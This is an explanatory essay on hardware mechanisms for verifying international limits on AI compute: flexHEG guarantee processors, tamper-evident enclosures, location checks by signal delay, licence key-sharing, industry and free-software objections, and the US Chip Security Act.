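A licence turns a whole chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that can also prove what they have been used for. The idea, called flexHEG, came from David Dalrymple, and its main purpose is to let rival states check each other's promises. Each AI chip would be in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that observes the chip's work, signs statements about that work and can block it.

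Suppose a state promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its rivals want proof, but the state doesn't want foreign inspectors to read its code. In a flexHEG system, every intermediate result would carry a signed count of the operations used to produce it. The next guarantee processor would add its own operations and pass on the total. At the end, the system would sign the statement "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" and keep everything else private. Because two chips may build on the same earlier result and count its operations twice, the system also needs a record of how all the calculations fit together, called a compute graph.

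*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then check and encrypt the data without relying on the AI chip's own reports. Google's Titan sits between a processor and its flash memory for the same reason.

An interlock has to keep up with much faster traffic than Titan does. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

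| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Work, as a share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Between neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Between the chip and the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

They favour putting the guarantee processor on the network card, because the card has the least traffic and other companies can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. But the processor would then have to read the AI chip's memory through components that an attacker might control, and these could return false data. It would therefore repeat a small sample of the calculations itself. For this, it would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

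The enclosure has to let heat out while keeping tools out. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, and any opening for air or coolant could also admit a probe. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but it makes repairs harder. If a sealed rack holds 72 chips and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 97.5%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack.

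When sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure could erase its keys or destroy the AI chip. Capacitors could apply too much voltage to the chip, or a small charge of nanothermite could burn it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects:

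- The tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years.
- The guarantee processor would take 12 to 44, including a study of existing network cards.
- The compute graph would take about 24.
- Software to check the graph against a rule would take 4 for basic rules and at least 10 more for sophisticated ones.

Petrie and Aarne put the cost at $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could happen within two to four years. If chip makers have to build the system into new designs, Petrie and Aarne expect the new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development.

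Under Dalrymple's original, more ambitious plan, the chips would have enforced an agreed set of rules automatically, without reporting to anyone, and would have rejected any later update that turned them into spying devices. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this. A chip used to search software for flaws can't determine whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them. States would want to inspect the new enclosures, so they would need to know where the chips were. And to reject spying updates, the permanent firmware would need an exact definition of spying.

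### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to oversee AI chips and rated how close each is to use.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Estimating a chip's location from signal delays, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG, built-in off-switches |
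| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

The methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that states could probably get around checks on or beside the chip until much more research is done. It proposes combining such checks with interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem, along with privacy and the many ways companies connect their chips.

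Because nobody can promise an enclosure that will keep out a determined state, Ansari would settle for one that shows when someone has opened it. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can alter individual chips, but training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Suppose a state has altered a fraction f of its chips, and inspectors examine n chips at random and recognise every altered one. The chance of catching the state is about:

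1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the state has altered 10% of its chips, inspectors who examine 50 have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it has altered only 1%, they need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance.

Tamper-evident seals are a good defence against a state that wants to cheat in secret. A state that openly leaves the treaty doesn't care about broken seals, and Petrie and Aarne write that only an enclosure that disables the chip could hold such a state to its promise. They also think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Ansari worries more about sabotage at the factory, where one hidden change to the design could affect every chip without breaking any seal.

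### Weights that leave the approved machines

A limit on AI chips can make a model harder to train, but the finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Storing each parameter in four bits would shrink the robot's model from 16 GB to 4 GB, small enough to fit on an ordinary gaming card, which has no guarantee processor and needs no licence.

Many models are already beyond such limits. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs run compressed versions on home computers. Gomes argues that restricting access pushes people towards unsupervised copies, and proposes checks in the hardware instead. But older computers without those checks can run the same files, and Gomes lists this older hardware among the problems to solve.

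A flexHEG system could protect a new model by never letting its weights leave the enclosure unencrypted. The guarantee processor would encrypt them with a fresh key, then encrypt that key separately for each approved machine. Even the developer could run the model only on those machines, with whatever safeguards the rules required.

This has to work on every approved machine, because one leak is enough. If 10,000 machines each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is:

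1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A customer may not need the weights, because they can use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Ansari also points out that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Limits on AI chips therefore work best for the largest new models, which still need thousands of the newest chips.

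### Who should hold the keys?

The main argument for enforceable limits is that a state will not restrain its own AI industry unless it knows that its rivals are doing the same. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model from game theory to ask when states would keep such an agreement. Suppose that a state that breaks it has a 75% chance of winning the race for AI, that the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, the expected value of breaking the agreement is:

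0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so with these numbers a state would be nearly indifferent between complying and breaking it. Faster detection lowers a violator's chance of winning, which makes complying more attractive. The result depends heavily on estimates that governments may not share.

Chip checks could also have more modest uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends chips that report their location and need regular authorisation. It presents these measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks might let governments allow exports they would otherwise ban.

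NVIDIA opposes kill switches and back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, explained why in an August 2025 blog post, days after China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Reber argued that criminals and hostile states would look for any built-in way to control a chip remotely, and that customers would lose trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber did not object to features that owners choose to switch on, such as software that locates a lost phone.

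NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips abroad, but the danger is real. Someone who shut down a regulator's licensing service could stop every chip that depended on it, including chips in hospitals, once the stored licences ran out. Stealing the regulator's licensing key would only allow a thief to issue extra licences, which would keep chips running. The argument is weaker against a published design that only reports a chip's location.

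Free-software campaigners have a more basic objection, which is that trusted computing lets companies decide what a person's own computer will do. Richard Stallman, who founded the movement, called it "treacherous computing" in 2002 for this reason. TiVo's video recorders, for example, used Linux, which anyone may modify, but would not run a modified version. In 2007 Stallman's foundation changed its main software licence to forbid this in consumer products.

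In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override". It would let the owner, but not malware, make the machine attest that it was running any software the owner chose, even if it wasn't. The hardware would still protect the owner from outsiders, but other people could no longer use it to control the owner. This would suit the warehouse if it only wanted protection from hackers, but it would make a treaty on AI chips useless, because any state could falsely attest that it was complying.

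The designers of flexHEG answer some of these objections. They want to publish the whole design and let each state cut open randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. They also suggest using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and following the majority, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not control the result. These measures would make back doors harder to hide, but they do not answer Stallman's objection, because the owner could read the rules and still not be able to change them.

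To avoid giving one government control, several could share the power to issue licences through M-of-N signing. If M of N states must sign each licence, any N − M + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. With five states, if all must sign, any one can stop the chips. If only three must sign, it takes three to stop the chips, but three can also approve something that the other two consider dangerous.

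Another safeguard is a reduced-performance mode that nobody can remove. This could let hospitals keep essential systems running during a dispute. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that if the mode had a security flaw, the designers could fix it only with the owners' cooperation.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of control over AI chips could be badly abused. They describe a version that only verifies claims and never stops a chip, which gives governments much less power but relies on other ways to punish cheating. Ansari doubts that engineering alone can solve the problem, because countries that import chips would still depend on the few that make them. For civilian chips today, verification alone seems better, since the enforcement hardware is unproven and a mistake or political dispute could shut down useful services.

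### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a bill of this more limited kind, aimed mainly at smuggling. One network that US authorities broke up in 2025 had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, according to Gomes.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement, which concerns finding chips rather than disabling them. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them.

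The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip itself. The last option relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A server in Singapore could therefore rule out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, as the chip's location. Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay, so to fake a closer location the owner would have to extract the chip's key and answer from somewhere nearer the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

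The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster says NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

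Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which could give an owner time to hide evidence. The tamper-evident approach has the same weakness, because random checks catch cheating only if the owner can't choose which chips the inspectors see.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require. If it chose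 inspections, chip makers would not have to change their hardware.
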